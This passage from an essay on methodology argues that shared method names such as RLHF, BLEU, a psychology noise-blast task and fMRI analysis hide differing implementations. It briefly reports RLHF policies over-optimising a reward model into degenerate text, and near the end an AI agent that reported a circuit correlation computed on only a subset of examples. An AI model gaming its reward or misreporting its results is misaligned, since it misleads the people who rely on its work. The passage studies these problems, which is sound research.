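Researchers working on reasoning models also disagree about whether to keep the KL term. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys attempts to replicate DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. Of the projects it covers, DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo omit the term and perform well, while Light-R1 and Logic-RL keep it and also report substantial gains. These projects differ in many other ways, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the term's effect.

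Two of the surveyed projects tested the KL penalty directly. Open-Reasoner-Zero found that the penalty could limit growth in answer length and might not be needed for large-scale training. Skywork-OR1 trained a 7B model with and without it. With the penalty, the policy soon returned almost to its starting point and its score on a mathematics competition stopped improving, so Skywork-OR1 left the penalty out.

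Applying this advice to RLHF would be risky. A checker that compares an answer with the known solution is hard to exploit, but a reward model only approximates what people want. The penalty limits how far the policy can exploit the errors in that approximation.

### Preferences without reinforcement learning, and without people

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the same objective as the classic pipeline but needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement-learning loop. The policy that maximises reward minus KL penalty has a known form,

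$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{SFT}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{SFT}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for two answers to one prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting this expression into the reward model's loss yields a loss for the policy itself:

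$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_{SFT}(y_c|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}{\pi_{SFT}(y_r|x)}\right)\right]$$

According to Lambert, DPO solves the same problem as PPO but is "not an RL algorithm". DPO normally learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, while PPO learns from new answers that the policy generates during training.

The derivation shows that the two methods share an ideal solution, but not that training reaches it. Huang and colleagues trained DPO models and reward models on the same pairs in the same order, with the same learning rate and batch size, then checked how often each ranked unseen pairs as people had. The rewards implied by the DPO models were less accurate than those from the reward models at all three model sizes. Huang and colleagues suspect several causes, including that DPO's loss applies to every token while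 the reward model's applies only to the last.

Developers can also replace the people. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares pairs of answers against written principles, and its verdicts help to train the reward model. Replacing the loop and replacing the people are independent choices:

| | People compare the answers | A model compares the answers |
|---|---|---|
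| Reinforcement-learning loop | classic RLHF | reinforcement learning from AI feedback |
| No loop | DPO on human preferences | DPO on synthetic preferences |

Using "RLHF" for all four combinations leaves it unclear whose preferences the model learned. In a relevant test, Huang and colleagues checked how often reward models they had trained on human judgements agreed with GPT-3.5. Average agreement was about 40% for the 1B model, 73% for the 2.8B model and 77% for the 6.9B model. The 1B model agreed with people on 63% of validation pairs, so its agreement with GPT-3.5 was a poor guide to its agreement with people.

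### Does RLHF make answers longer?

People often attribute a failure to RLHF in general when the evidence comes from one variant. A common example is the claim that RLHF makes models long-winded. Lambert describes a length bias in early RLHF systems, and in Huang and colleagues' experiments the PPO models generally wrote longer summaries than the SFT models.

Huang and colleagues also tested an optional step called reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch. With whitening, the summaries were shorter and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, the models with and without whitening performed about equally well. Whitening seems to have mainly changed the length of the summaries, and GPT-3.5 favoured longer ones.

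The formula suggests how a rescaling could affect length. If $m$ is the average reward per token and $s$ the standard deviation, the code replaces each reward $r$ with

$$\frac{r-m}{s} + m = \frac{r}{s} + m\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

The last term is a constant that every token receives. Suppose a 50-token summary receives a reward of 4.5 at its end and nothing elsewhere. Then $m$ is 0.09, $s$ is 0.63 and the constant is about −0.05, so ten extra tokens lower the total reward by about half a point. With a negative average reward, the constant would be positive and longer summaries would receive more reward. This shows that "RLHF" can include a small length penalty that is not in the objective, though whether it fully explains the shorter summaries is untested.

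Over-optimisation, in which a policy earns high rewards for bad text, also varied between runs with the same specification. The four 1B runs were meant to differ only in random seed, but two moved unusually far from the SFT model, with KL divergences of around 50 and 85. At $\beta = 0.05$, the KL penalty lowered their rewards by about 2.5 and 4.25 points, but their total rewards were still higher than those of the other two runs. Their summaries included long strings of words without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred them to the human references less than 20% of the time.

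## Earlier cases in translation research, psychology and brain imaging

Researchers in other fields used one name for differing implementations before alignment researchers did, and in some fields they measured the consequences. The shared name referred to a score in machine translation, a laboratory task in psychology, and a whole kind of analysis in brain imaging.

### BLEU scores

BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy), which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, rates a machine translation by comparing it with a human one, the reference. A program counts how many of the output's single words, and how many of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference. If $p_n$ is the matching share for runs of $n$ words, the usual score is

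$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times BP \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

The brevity penalty $BP$ lowers the score of an output that is shorter than the reference.

Before it can count words, the program has to decide what a word is. It may treat "rich-text" as one word or split it into two, and it may separate punctuation from the word before it or leave it attached. This step is tokenisation. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, tested its effect on the output of one translation system from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual competition. He processed the same translations and references in several ways, including these:

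| Processing | English to Russian | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser from the Moses toolkit | 33.3 | 31.2 |
| The same, with compounds split | 33.3 | 31.7 |
| WMT's own tokeniser | 32.0 | 33.0 |
| WMT's own tokeniser, ignoring capital letters | 32.8 | 34.2 |

Across 12 language directions, the gap between the highest and lowest of the first three rows averaged about 1 point and reached 1.8. Post notes that such gaps are often much larger than the gains researchers report for new methods. A fixed conversion can't correct for them, because WMT's tokeniser lowered the Russian score and raised the English one.

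The number of human reference translations also affects the score, since a second one gives the output more phrases to match. On an English–Finnish test, the same system scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two.

Post then tried to work out which settings seven influential papers had used. He could not fully tell for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Even the name of a test set could be ambiguous. The 2014 English–German set exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, which many researchers did not know.

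Post also wrote a program, SacreBLEU, that makes most of these decisions for the user. It downloads the reference translations, applies WMT's tokeniser to them and prints a signature, a string of short codes that record the settings. For instance, `tok.13a` stands for the 13a tokeniser and `#.1` for a single reference. Post's example signature also records that capital letters counted, that the translation was from English to German, and that the program was version 1.2.10 and used the 2014 test set and exponential smoothing (a rule for runs of words with no matches).

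Post pointed to the neighbouring field of parsing as a model. Researchers there had compared scores safely for decades because they all used the same program, with a settings file that specified details such as whether punctuation counts.

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, annotated 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems. Of these, 98.8% reported BLEU and 74.3% relied on it alone. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers compared their own scores with scores copied from earlier papers. Use of SacreBLEU had grown since 2018 but was still far from general, even though the survey counted any paper that had scored at least one system with it. Some researchers compared a SacreBLEU score with a score from another program, and many left out the signature, which defeats SacreBLEU's purpose.

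Marie and colleagues showed that comparing BLEU scores copied from different papers can mislead, because text processing can change a score by more than the difference between systems. On a Japanese–English task, the two best systems by BLEU were 1.1 points apart. Applying common processing steps to the second-placed system's output and to the references raised its score from 25.5 to 27.8, about twice that gap. The same steps changed chrF, which compares runs of characters instead of words, only from 0.536 to 0.541. Few researchers used scores that were less sensitive to tokenisation. Marie and colleagues suspect that researchers kept using BLEU partly to compare their results with earlier work, but differences in processing often made that comparison impossible.

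More recent work suggests that using SacreBLEU has become normal. *TensorBLEU* (2025), which presents a faster BLEU program for use during training, calls SacreBLEU the gold standard for published results. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), a thesis, uses it by default. Two works are too few to show how common SacreBLEU is across the field, or how many papers now print its signature.

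Researchers who use the same program can also choose an unsuitable setting. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) scores a sentence of glosses, which are written labels for signs, such as "HAMBURG1\*". SacreBLEU's default tokeniser splits off the asterisks and a dollar sign, so seven labels become 11 words, and three of the asterisks count as correctly translated words. The sentence scores 25.61 with the default and 10.18 with tokenisation switched off, as the paper recommends. The signatures would show that the two scores aren't comparable, but a reader would still need to know why the lower one is more appropriate. The gap would probably be smaller over a full test set.

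### The noise-blast test

In the Competitive Reaction Time Task (CRTT), participants believe they are competing with another person to react faster. The winner of each round gets to punish the loser with a blast of noise, choosing its volume and often its duration. In fact there is no opponent, and a program decides who wins and how loud the supposed opponent's blasts are. Psychologists treat louder and longer blasts as a sign of aggression. The original 1967 version used electric shocks, and the task became the most common laboratory measure of aggressive behaviour in adults.

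After 25 rounds, the researcher has a list of volumes and durations to turn into a score. Some teams added the volume and duration from the first round only, because nobody had provoked the participant yet. Others multiplied volume by the logarithm of duration, or by its square root. One team counted how often participants chose a volume of 8 or more out of 10. Researchers sometimes changed their method from one paper to the next.

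Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014), in *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, took 13 of these scores and applied all that fitted to the data from three of their own experiments on video games:

| Groups compared | Participants | Scores applied | Scores with p < 0.05 | Range of p-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent and non-violent versions of a role-playing game | 214 | 13 | 0 | 0.070 to 0.934 |
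| Violent and non-violent versions of a shooting game | 84 | 13 | 2 | below 0.001 to 0.959 |
| Losers and winners of a football game | 76 | 6 | 1 | 0.043 to 0.212 |

In the shooting-game experiment, participants who had played the violent version chose high volumes more often (p < 0.001) and chose higher volumes on average after losing a round (p = 0.045). The other 11 scores showed no significant effect, including average volume over all rounds (p = 0.074) and the score from the original study, the average of volume times duration (p = 0.099). Using data from the same 84 people, a team could have reported that violent games make people more aggressive if it counted high volumes, or that they have no effect if it used average duration.

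Elson and colleagues say that the data could also support the opposite conclusion. Players of the violent version also chose volumes from 1 to 3 more often (p = 0.002), which someone could present as reduced aggression. This argument is weaker because the count of low volumes was not one of the 13 scores. They added it to find out why the large difference in high volumes had so little effect on the average. A player who always chooses 5 and one who alternates between 1 and 9 have the same average, but only the second chooses any high volumes. The two scores have different estimands, since the average measures how loud the blasts are overall and the count of high volumes measures how often they are extreme.

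Having many scores to choose from also makes false positives more likely, just as extra tries raise an attack success rate. If a game had no effect and the 13 scores were independent, at least one would have a p-value below 0.05 about 49% of the time. The real chance is lower because the scores overlap. In the role-playing experiment, participants' average volume and average duration had a correlation of 0.82. But the chance is still more than 5% for a researcher who tries all the scores and reports the best. The result for the count of high volumes in the shooting-game experiment is unlikely to be a false positive, since it would pass a threshold 13 times as strict. The two results just below 0.05 would not pass that threshold.

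Rescoring can't show the effect of choices researchers made before collecting the data. One such choice is how the imaginary opponent behaves. In the role-playing experiment, where the opponent's blasts became more intense over time, its settings in the previous round accounted for an average of 39% of the variation in a participant's volumes. In the shooting-game experiment, where its settings were random, the outcome and settings of the previous round together accounted for only 13%. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the pattern of blasts may not explain the difference, but teams that use different patterns can't assume their scores measure the same thing.

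*The competitive reaction time task* (2019) defends the task, arguing that its flexibility lets researchers test a wide range of hypotheses. Elson and colleagues partly agree, since they recommend the first round for studying unprovoked aggression and the later rounds for studying retaliation. But they object that many papers give no reason for the score they use, and that some teams seem to have picked it after seeing the data.

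Researchers have been slow to agree on a standard. Ferguson and colleagues proposed a standard version in 2008, but only a few researchers had adopted it by 2014. Elson and colleagues recommended it as a default while admitting that, until someone validates the task, any variant is technically as good as any other. Their own experiments had used three different versions and three different scores. Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues, in *Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression*, later offered a free platform for running the task and a scoring method derived from data, but still described the scoring as unstandardised. SacreBLEU could adopt the settings of an established competition, whereas this task has no accepted reference point on which to base a standard.

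### Brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, by tracking changes in blood oxygen. Before claiming that a region "was more active", researchers have to correct for head movement, align each brain with a common template, blur the images to reduce noise, fit a statistical model and decide which differences are large enough to count.

*On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds* (Carp, 2012) summarises Carp's survey of 241 published fMRI studies. He counted 32 reported software packages, treating versions as separate, and 207 combinations of design and analysis steps. The width of the blur applied to the images ranged from 3 to 12 millimetres. Many studies didn't describe important steps, so the survey probably understated the variety. Carp called for standard reporting rules like those for clinical trials, and told The Psychologist, the magazine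 of the British Psychological Society, that he saw no sign of dishonesty. He thought researchers were following the norms of their field, which did not require enough detail.

To test whether this variety affected results, Carp took one existing dataset, in which 13 people had to press a button and sometimes stop themselves. He listed ten analysis steps with two to four common options each and ran all 6,912 combinations. Each analysis compared successful stopping with ordinary button presses and produced a z-value for each point in the brain, which measures the strength of the difference relative to the noise. At the median point, the highest and lowest z-values across the analyses were 3.44 apart. For comparison, a single test conventionally counts as significant at a z-value of about 2. The results varied most where activity was strongest on average.

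The location of the strongest activity also varied. In the left hemisphere, it fell at 672 different points depending on the combination, some of them at opposite ends of the brain. But Carp also found that many combinations put the peak in the same few regions, such as the superior temporal gyrus at the side of the head.

A brain scan covers tens of thousands of points, so researchers have to guard against false positives. In many papers they report only that they "corrected for multiple comparisons". This phrase is another jingle, because it covers corrections that offer quite different guarantees. Carp applied five of them to every map in his experiment, producing 34,560 corrected maps. Some of the corrections limit the chance of even one false positive anywhere in the brain to 5%. Another allows false positives as long as they make up no more than about 5% of the points it marks as active.

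Carp gave every combination equal weight, whereas real researchers have habits and preferences. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, let researchers choose how to analyze the data. They gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles, and asked them to test the same nine hypotheses, each a yes/no question about activity in a particular brain region. No two teams chose identical workflows.

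How well the teams agreed depends on which outputs one compares. According to *Go Figure*, their yes/no answers differed substantially on most of the hypotheses, and the maps that showed only significant activity overlapped little. The teams had also submitted versions of their maps with no cut-off applied, which had a value at every point, and a large group of these correlated strongly with one another. *Go Figure* objects that other researchers have overwhelmingly cited the study for the disagreement and neglected the agreement.

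A threshold can turn a small difference between results into opposite answers. If the threshold is 3.1 and two teams obtain 3.0 and 3.2 for a region, one answers no and the other yes. The correlation between maps can instead hide a difference, because it ignores scale. A map whose values are all half as large as another's correlates perfectly with it, yet far fewer of its points may pass the threshold. Strong correlations therefore show that teams found similar patterns of activity, but not that they agreed on how strong it was. These correlations also cover only a large group of the 70 teams.

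Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues urged researchers to share their workflows and to report several analyses of the same data, which goes beyond the fuller reporting that Carp had wanted. Some later work has taken this up. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* uses the uncut maps of 55 of the teams to develop ways of combining results from many pipelines, assuming that every pipeline is valid. *HCP Multi-Pipeline* provides a dataset for studying variation between pipelines. According to *Successful reproduction of a large EEG study across software packages*, the 70-team study also inspired EEGManyPipelines, a project that applies the design to recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG).

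### Three designs

Marie and colleagues' annotation of 769 papers and Carp's survey of 241 studies are audits of published reports. An audit shows how many specifications share a name and how often researchers state them. It needs no new experiments, so it can cover a whole literature. But it misses unreported choices and can't show whether the differences it finds would have changed a result. For example, the 207 combinations in Carp's survey might all have led to the same maps.

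Rescoring the same data in different ways, as Post did with translations, Elson and colleagues with noise blasts, and Carp with 6,912 combinations of analysis choices, directly measures how much those choices change the results. Because everything else stays fixed, researchers can also trace a difference to a particular choice, such as the tokeniser or the width of the blur applied to brain scans. Miller and colleagues did much the same when they retested one circuit with different ablations. The weakness of this approach is that the researcher chooses which options to test. A method will look less stable when tested with many unusual options than with a few similar ones, so the spread of results is a poor guide to how much the findings of two typical papers would differ.

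Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave many teams the same material. This design replaces the list of analysis options with the choices that practising researchers make, including mistakes and steps that no one would have thought to list. It comes closest to showing how much a published result depends on who did the analysis, at least for the kind of team that volunteers. It is also by far the most laborious, and it is poor at finding causes. When two teams differ in a dozen steps and reach different results, someone has to rescore the data one step at a time to learn which steps mattered.

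## Why counting named methods overstates agreement

An audit, a rescoring study or a many-team experiment requires someone to check what researchers did, not just which method they named. Most surveys of AI safety research count names or topics, which is quicker. How badly such a count can mislead depends on which choices each name leaves open. The table sorts open choices from the five alignment cases by whether they mainly change the question an experiment answers, the size of the effect it reports, or the object it produces, such as a circuit or a trained model.

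| Method name | What the name fixes | Choices that change the question | Choices that change the size of the effect | Choices that change the object produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | copying activations from one run into another | which word to corrupt; restoring or corrupting | probability or logit difference; how many layers at once | noise or a different word (list of important heads) |
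| Ablation | replacing an activation to remove information | zero or mean; removing a circuit or isolating it | number of prompts in an average; order of averaging | how a search combines its estimates (circuit) |
| Steering vectors | adding a vector to activations | scoring an answer letter or free text | coefficient; length of the vector; number of tokens steered | texts compared; mean or principal component (vector) |
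| Red-teaming | trying to make a system misbehave | success criterion; one try or the best of many | choice of judge; attack settings | testers and their instructions (list of faults) |
| RLHF | training a model towards preferred answers | whose preferences; which divergence to penalise | strength of the penalty; scaling of rewards | nearly all of them (trained model) |

Several choices belong in more than one column. For example, using noise instead of a different word in activation patching changed both the list of heads and the height of the peak across layers. The sorting is still useful because readers can sometimes adjust for a difference in size, as when a smaller coefficient offsets a longer steering vector. But they can't convert a success rate for single responses into a rate for the best of 392 without knowing how often each request succeeds.

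Unlike the other four methods, RLHF produces a model that people keep using after the experiment, so an unreported choice can still affect them. For example, two teams might report the same average reward for models that write answers of quite different lengths.

### How likely two users are to match

Suppose a name leaves $k$ choices open, and two researchers who use it make the same decision on each with probability $q$. If the choices are independent, the probability that they match on all of them is

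$$q^k$$

Miller and colleagues list six choices for ablation. With $q = 0.7$, two papers that share the name would share the full specification only about 12% of the time ($0.7^6 \approx 0.12$).

A field can look fairly orderly and still have a $q$ of 0.7. If 82% of researchers take the more popular of two options, two random researchers make the same choice with probability $0.82^2 + 0.18^2 \approx 0.70$. Every choice could have a clear favourite while only one pair of researchers in eight shared the same specification. More choices make a full match even less likely. Huang and colleagues list 25 implementation details for RLHF, and two teams that matched on each with probability 0.9 would match on all 25 only 7% of the time.

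A complete match is a strict test, however. If two researchers have a 0.7 chance of agreeing on each of six choices, they agree on 4.2 of them on average, and there is a 42% chance that they agree on at least five. If only two of the six affect the result, the probability that they agree on both is $0.7^2 = 0.49$. So $k$ should count only the choices that matter, and identifying those requires experiments.

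Choices are also rarely independent, because people copy code and settings from each other. Suppose 40% of pairs use the same software with its default settings and match on everything, while the other pairs match on each choice half the time. Each choice still matches in 70% of pairs overall, but the probability of a complete match rises from 12% to

$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5^6 \approx 0.41$$

It can't exceed 70%, which it reaches only if the same pairs match on all six choices.

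Dependence between choices can also lower the share of complete matches. A team that needs something new to publish might copy an earlier study and change exactly one of its six choices. If each choice is equally likely to be the one that changes, the two studies match on any given choice with probability 5/6, or 83%. If the choices were independent, the studies would match on all six 33% of the time, but in this case they never do. The rate of agreement on each choice therefore doesn't determine the rate of agreement on all of them.

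### When a label spreads and agreement falls

Counting labels can also make agreement appear to rise when it is falling. Suppose ten papers appear on a topic each year. In the first year, four use a label, all for the same variant. In the second year, eight use it, but for four different variants.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that use the label | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Variants | 1 | 4, with two papers each |
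| Pairs of papers that share the label | 6 of 45 | 28 of 45 |
| Pairs of papers that share a variant | 6 of 45 | 4 of 45 |

Ten papers form 45 pairs. Eight of the papers use the label, so 28 pairs share it. But those eight papers split into four variants of two papers each, so only four pairs share a variant. Counting names therefore shows agreement rising from 13% of pairs to 62%, although comparing the methods shows it falling from 13% to 9%.

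The fall depends on the number of variants. If the eight papers used three variants, in groups of three, three and two, seven pairs would share a variant, one more than in the first year. The example is invented, and nobody has shown that the literature on activation patching or any other alignment method developed like this. But a label can become more common with either outcome, so we can't infer from its growth which one occurred.

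### One method under several names

Counting names can also understate agreement. If ten papers use the same specification, but five call it activation patching and five call it causal tracing, only 20 of the 45 pairs of papers share a name, even though every pair shares the specification.

Such splits are more likely between communities that don't read each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, warn that when AI safety and AI ethics researchers work in parallel without engaging with each other, one group may rediscover the other's concepts and tools without citing them. They also call value alignment an overloaded notion. Work on it can fall under "normative and moral reasoning" in their ethics categories and "reward modelling and learning" in their safety categories.

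Synonyms are easier to deal with than hidden variants, because a knowledgeable reader can often identify and merge them from the text of the papers. Once a reader has merged them all, any two papers with the same specification share a label, so the number of pairs that share a label is an upper limit on the number that make the same choices. The true number may be lower, but the count doesn't show by how much. The count also puts no upper limit on the other kind of implementation-level agreement, because two methods with different names can give the same answer on the same material.

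### What surveys of the field can support

The survey by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh is among the most detailed of its kind. They collected 1,780 papers on AI safety and 1,775 on AI ethics, and developed 70 specific categories for how safety researchers try to reduce risks, such as circuit analysis and preference learning from human feedback. One of them then assigned up to three categories to each paper after reading only its title and abstract, with the papers in random order and the list of categories shuffled each time.

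Counting named methods is a reasonable way to find out what people work on. It supports the finding that circuit analysis is common in AI safety and almost absent from AI ethics. It can't show whether two papers on circuit analysis replaced activations with zeros or with means, because few abstracts mention that detail. The same technique can also serve different purposes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that researchers in both fields use autoencoders, in ethics to study bias in a model's representations and in safety to discover interpretable concepts. Because only one person assigned the categories, nobody knows how often a second reader would have chosen the same ones.

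Other surveys cover more papers in less depth. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examines 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences over six years. Among other things, it measures how much of the research concerns safety and whether abstracts describe harm to people in terms of safety or ethics. With so many papers, it can track small shifts in attention and language.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) presents a word cloud of terms from titles and abstracts, sized by tf-idf score. Standard tf-idf multiplies how often a term occurs in a text by $\log(N/n)$, where $N$ is the number of texts and $n$ is the number that contain the term. If every paper contained the words "activation patching", $\log(N/n)$ would be zero and the term would disappear from the cloud. Tf-idf is good for finding what distinguishes papers, but it can't measure how far they have converged on a name, let alone on a procedure.

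*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) uses a language model to group AI papers from 2020 to 2025 by topic, finds that safety and robustness grew fastest, and describes the overall pattern as a "clear paradigm transition". The counts are evidence that the field's subject has changed, but a paradigm in Kuhn's sense also requires shared examples and standards, which a field can develop long after it takes up a new subject.

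Reading the papers more closely is possible but takes a lot of work. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) coded the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of 172 papers, then excluded 87 and coded the other 85 in full. One of its categories is for papers that develop a specific alignment technique. Counting the papers in that category shows how many propose techniques, but not whether any two propose the same one.

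Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, counts practices instead of names. In a pilot study of ten papers, including four on RLHF, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation and two on mechanistic interpretability, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, but only one met the standard for complete reporting. The 95% confidence interval for independent verification runs from 0% to 28%, which Navaie takes as proof that the practice can't be common. That is a strong conclusion to draw from ten papers coded by one person, because the interval accounts for chance in the selection of papers but not for coding mistakes. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is under way. Even the pilot bears more directly on agreement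 than a count of names does, because it records whether anyone has checked one team's result against another's.

### Cooperation without identical practice

One could reply that shared names were never supposed to guarantee identical practice. "Activation patching" refers to a real family of techniques, and the name helps people find each other's work, share code and teach newcomers. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, a well-known account of this kind of cooperation from the sociology of science, Star and Griesemer (1989) studied the history of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley from 1907 to 1939. Professional biologists, amateur collectors, trappers and university administrators all contributed to the museum, although they wanted different things from it. Star and Griesemer concluded that people can cooperate in science without consensus.

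They attributed this partly to boundary objects, which are loose enough for each group to adapt to its own needs but firm enough for all of them to recognise. California itself was one, since the collectors' maps showed campsites and trails and the biologists' maps showed ecological zones, but both had the same outline. A method name can work in a similar way. A regulator, a security company and a machine-learning laboratory can all agree that a system needs red-teaming before they agree on what that involves.

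Star and Griesemer's explanation depends as much on strictly standardised methods as on boundary objects. Joseph Grinnell, the museum's first director, had collectors record the habitat and time of each capture in a standard notebook and preserve their specimens in a prescribed way. They didn't need to share his views on evolution or have any of their own. Alignment researchers are in almost the opposite position when they share a method's name and general idea but not its details. They have enough in common to organise a conference together, but not to pool their measurements safely.

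Participants at the museum pooled only the information that the collection depended on and could otherwise work differently, and Grinnell kept his rules simple enough to follow on a camping trip. Patching studies could similarly use different software and tasks, as long as they had a common way of recording the choices that affect the result. This would be harder to enforce than Grinnell's rules, because collectors had to meet his standards to get money or scientific recognition from the museum, and nobody in alignment research has that power.

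Later users of the idea often kept only the part about flexibility. Star objected to this in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010), arguing that boundary objects are not useful at every scale or without the rest of the model. Joan Fujimura, a sociologist who studied cancer research, thought that boundary objects alone were too loose to explain how scientists settle on facts. She proposed the standardised package, which combines a shared theory with standard techniques. In the 1980s, for example, cancer researchers combined oncogene theory with recombinant DNA tools. Laboratories could use such a package on their own problems and still produce results that others could build on. HarmBench, with its fixed requests and judge, is closer to a standardised package than the name "red-teaming" alone.

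### Agreement between different procedures

A different reply is that variety strengthens a field's findings. If several methods lead to the same conclusion, a flaw in one of them can't explain it. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls such conclusions robust. To show that a conclusion is robust, researchers look for results that stay the same across several independent procedures, determine how far the agreement extends, and explain where it fails.

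Wimsatt supports this with a simple probability calculation. If a conclusion has $m$ independent derivations and each fails with probability $p$, they all fail with probability $p^m$. With $p = 0.1$ and three derivations, that is 0.1%. If a single derivation has $m$ steps that all have to work, and each fails with probability $p$, it succeeds with probability $(1-p)^m$, which is only 35% for ten steps at the same $p$. A complete match between two specifications is like the long derivation, because one mismatch is enough to break it.

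The calculation for several derivations holds only if they are independent. If three analyses all rely on the same faulty judge, the risk that all three fail can be as high as 10%, the same as for one analysis. Wimsatt calls the resulting false confidence illusory robustness. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study contains a mild case. They had a language model score how far each paper engages with the other field and how far it integrates the two, and they scored a subset themselves. Agreement was modest at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Where the scores differed, they read the model's reasons and revised their own scores when the reasons convinced them. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but by then the two sets of scores were no longer independent.

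Methods with different names aren't necessarily independent. PPO and DPO are different algorithms, but if developers train one model with each on the same preference pairs, both models learn from the same annotators' mistakes. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines shared failures among techniques meant to make models safe through training and design. Combining several of these techniques protects against a failure only if they don't all fail in the same circumstances.

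Philosophers disagree about what kind of variety counts. Schupbach finds the usual probabilistic definitions unsatisfactory and proposes one based on explanation. On a view like this, a further test adds most when it can rule out another explanation for the earlier results. Li and Subramani's second ablation did this by making it unlikely that the choice of zeros explained their result. Repeating the first ablation with a few more prompts would not have done so.

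In the invented trend, the eight papers of the second year could therefore be better evidence than eight identical ones, which would all have the same biases. But they would have to address the same question, and someone would have to compare their answers. If they studied different models and reported incomparable scores, their variety would prove nothing, yet the label count would still be eight.

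### Different operations, different concepts

The physicist Percy Bridgman would have objected to the shared names. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he argued that a concept means nothing more than the operations by which we apply it. Measuring a house with a rod and measuring the distance to the moon with light are different operations, so strictly they involve two concepts of length and should have two names. Bridgman faced this problem in his own laboratory, which reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had achieved before, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). The existing gauges broke down, so he had to establish new ways of measuring what he still called pressure.

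Bridgman's view counts against both defences of shared names. A name that everyone recognises can hide differences in what people measure. Agreement between two procedures doesn't prove that they measure the same thing, and Bridgman considered it only a practical reason for keeping one name.

Taken literally, the view is unworkable. *Operationism again* recounts Bertrand Russell's 1928 objection that two different rulers would also give two concepts of length, as would one ruler used at two different times. The philosopher Carl Hempel complained that concepts would multiply without end, and that scientists would lose the unified account of nature they were looking for. Carp's 6,912 ways of analysing one brain-imaging dataset would each need a separate name.

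A weaker version is more useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bridgman assumed by default that different methods measure different things, and thought that anyone who claimed otherwise had to show it. At minimum, the methods had to give the same results wherever both could be used. Alignment researchers could likewise treat variants of a method as different until someone has run them on the same material and found that they agree.

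Bridgman also argued, sensibly, that a report should treat no detail as irrelevant until an experiment has shown it to be. He accepted that physicists don't describe the exact path of a measuring rod from one position to the next, because experience had shown that the path makes no difference, but he warned that more accurate measurements might one day reveal an effect. By this rule, a team that repeats Huang and colleagues' summarisation work could reasonably leave out which side of the text it padded, since they found that this had almost no effect, but it would have to report whether the KL penalty was part of the reward or the loss.

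Variation is therefore valuable when researchers report it and compare the results. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the comparison came late. Two peer-reviewed studies, from 2023 and 2024, gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study in 2025 found that both were partly right but that differences in method had made their results incomparable. Wimsatt's last step, explaining why agreement failed, had taken a separate research project. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and partial findings that don't fit into a paper, so that others can find such conflicts sooner.

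## How to measure agreement between implementations

Two teams that use the same method can agree in their procedures and in their results. A researcher can measure agreement in procedures by listing the choices the method leaves open, recording what each team chose and counting the matches. To measure agreement in results, the researcher runs several variants of the method on the same model and data and compares the answers.

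### Coding the choices

Coders, who read each study and enter its choices in a table, need the list of choices before they start. Otherwise they may look for something in the tenth paper that they hadn't thought of when they read the first. Studies that vary a method's settings are a good source for the list. For ablation, Miller and colleagues give six choices, and the metric is a seventh.

Coders should read the code as well as the paper, because the two can differ. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI system that reads a piece of research, then inspects and runs its code. They tried it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 of them by AI agents. In one of these, the report gave a logit correlation of 0.66 for a circuit, but a rerun gave 0.72. The agent had computed the original figure on only a subset of the examples.

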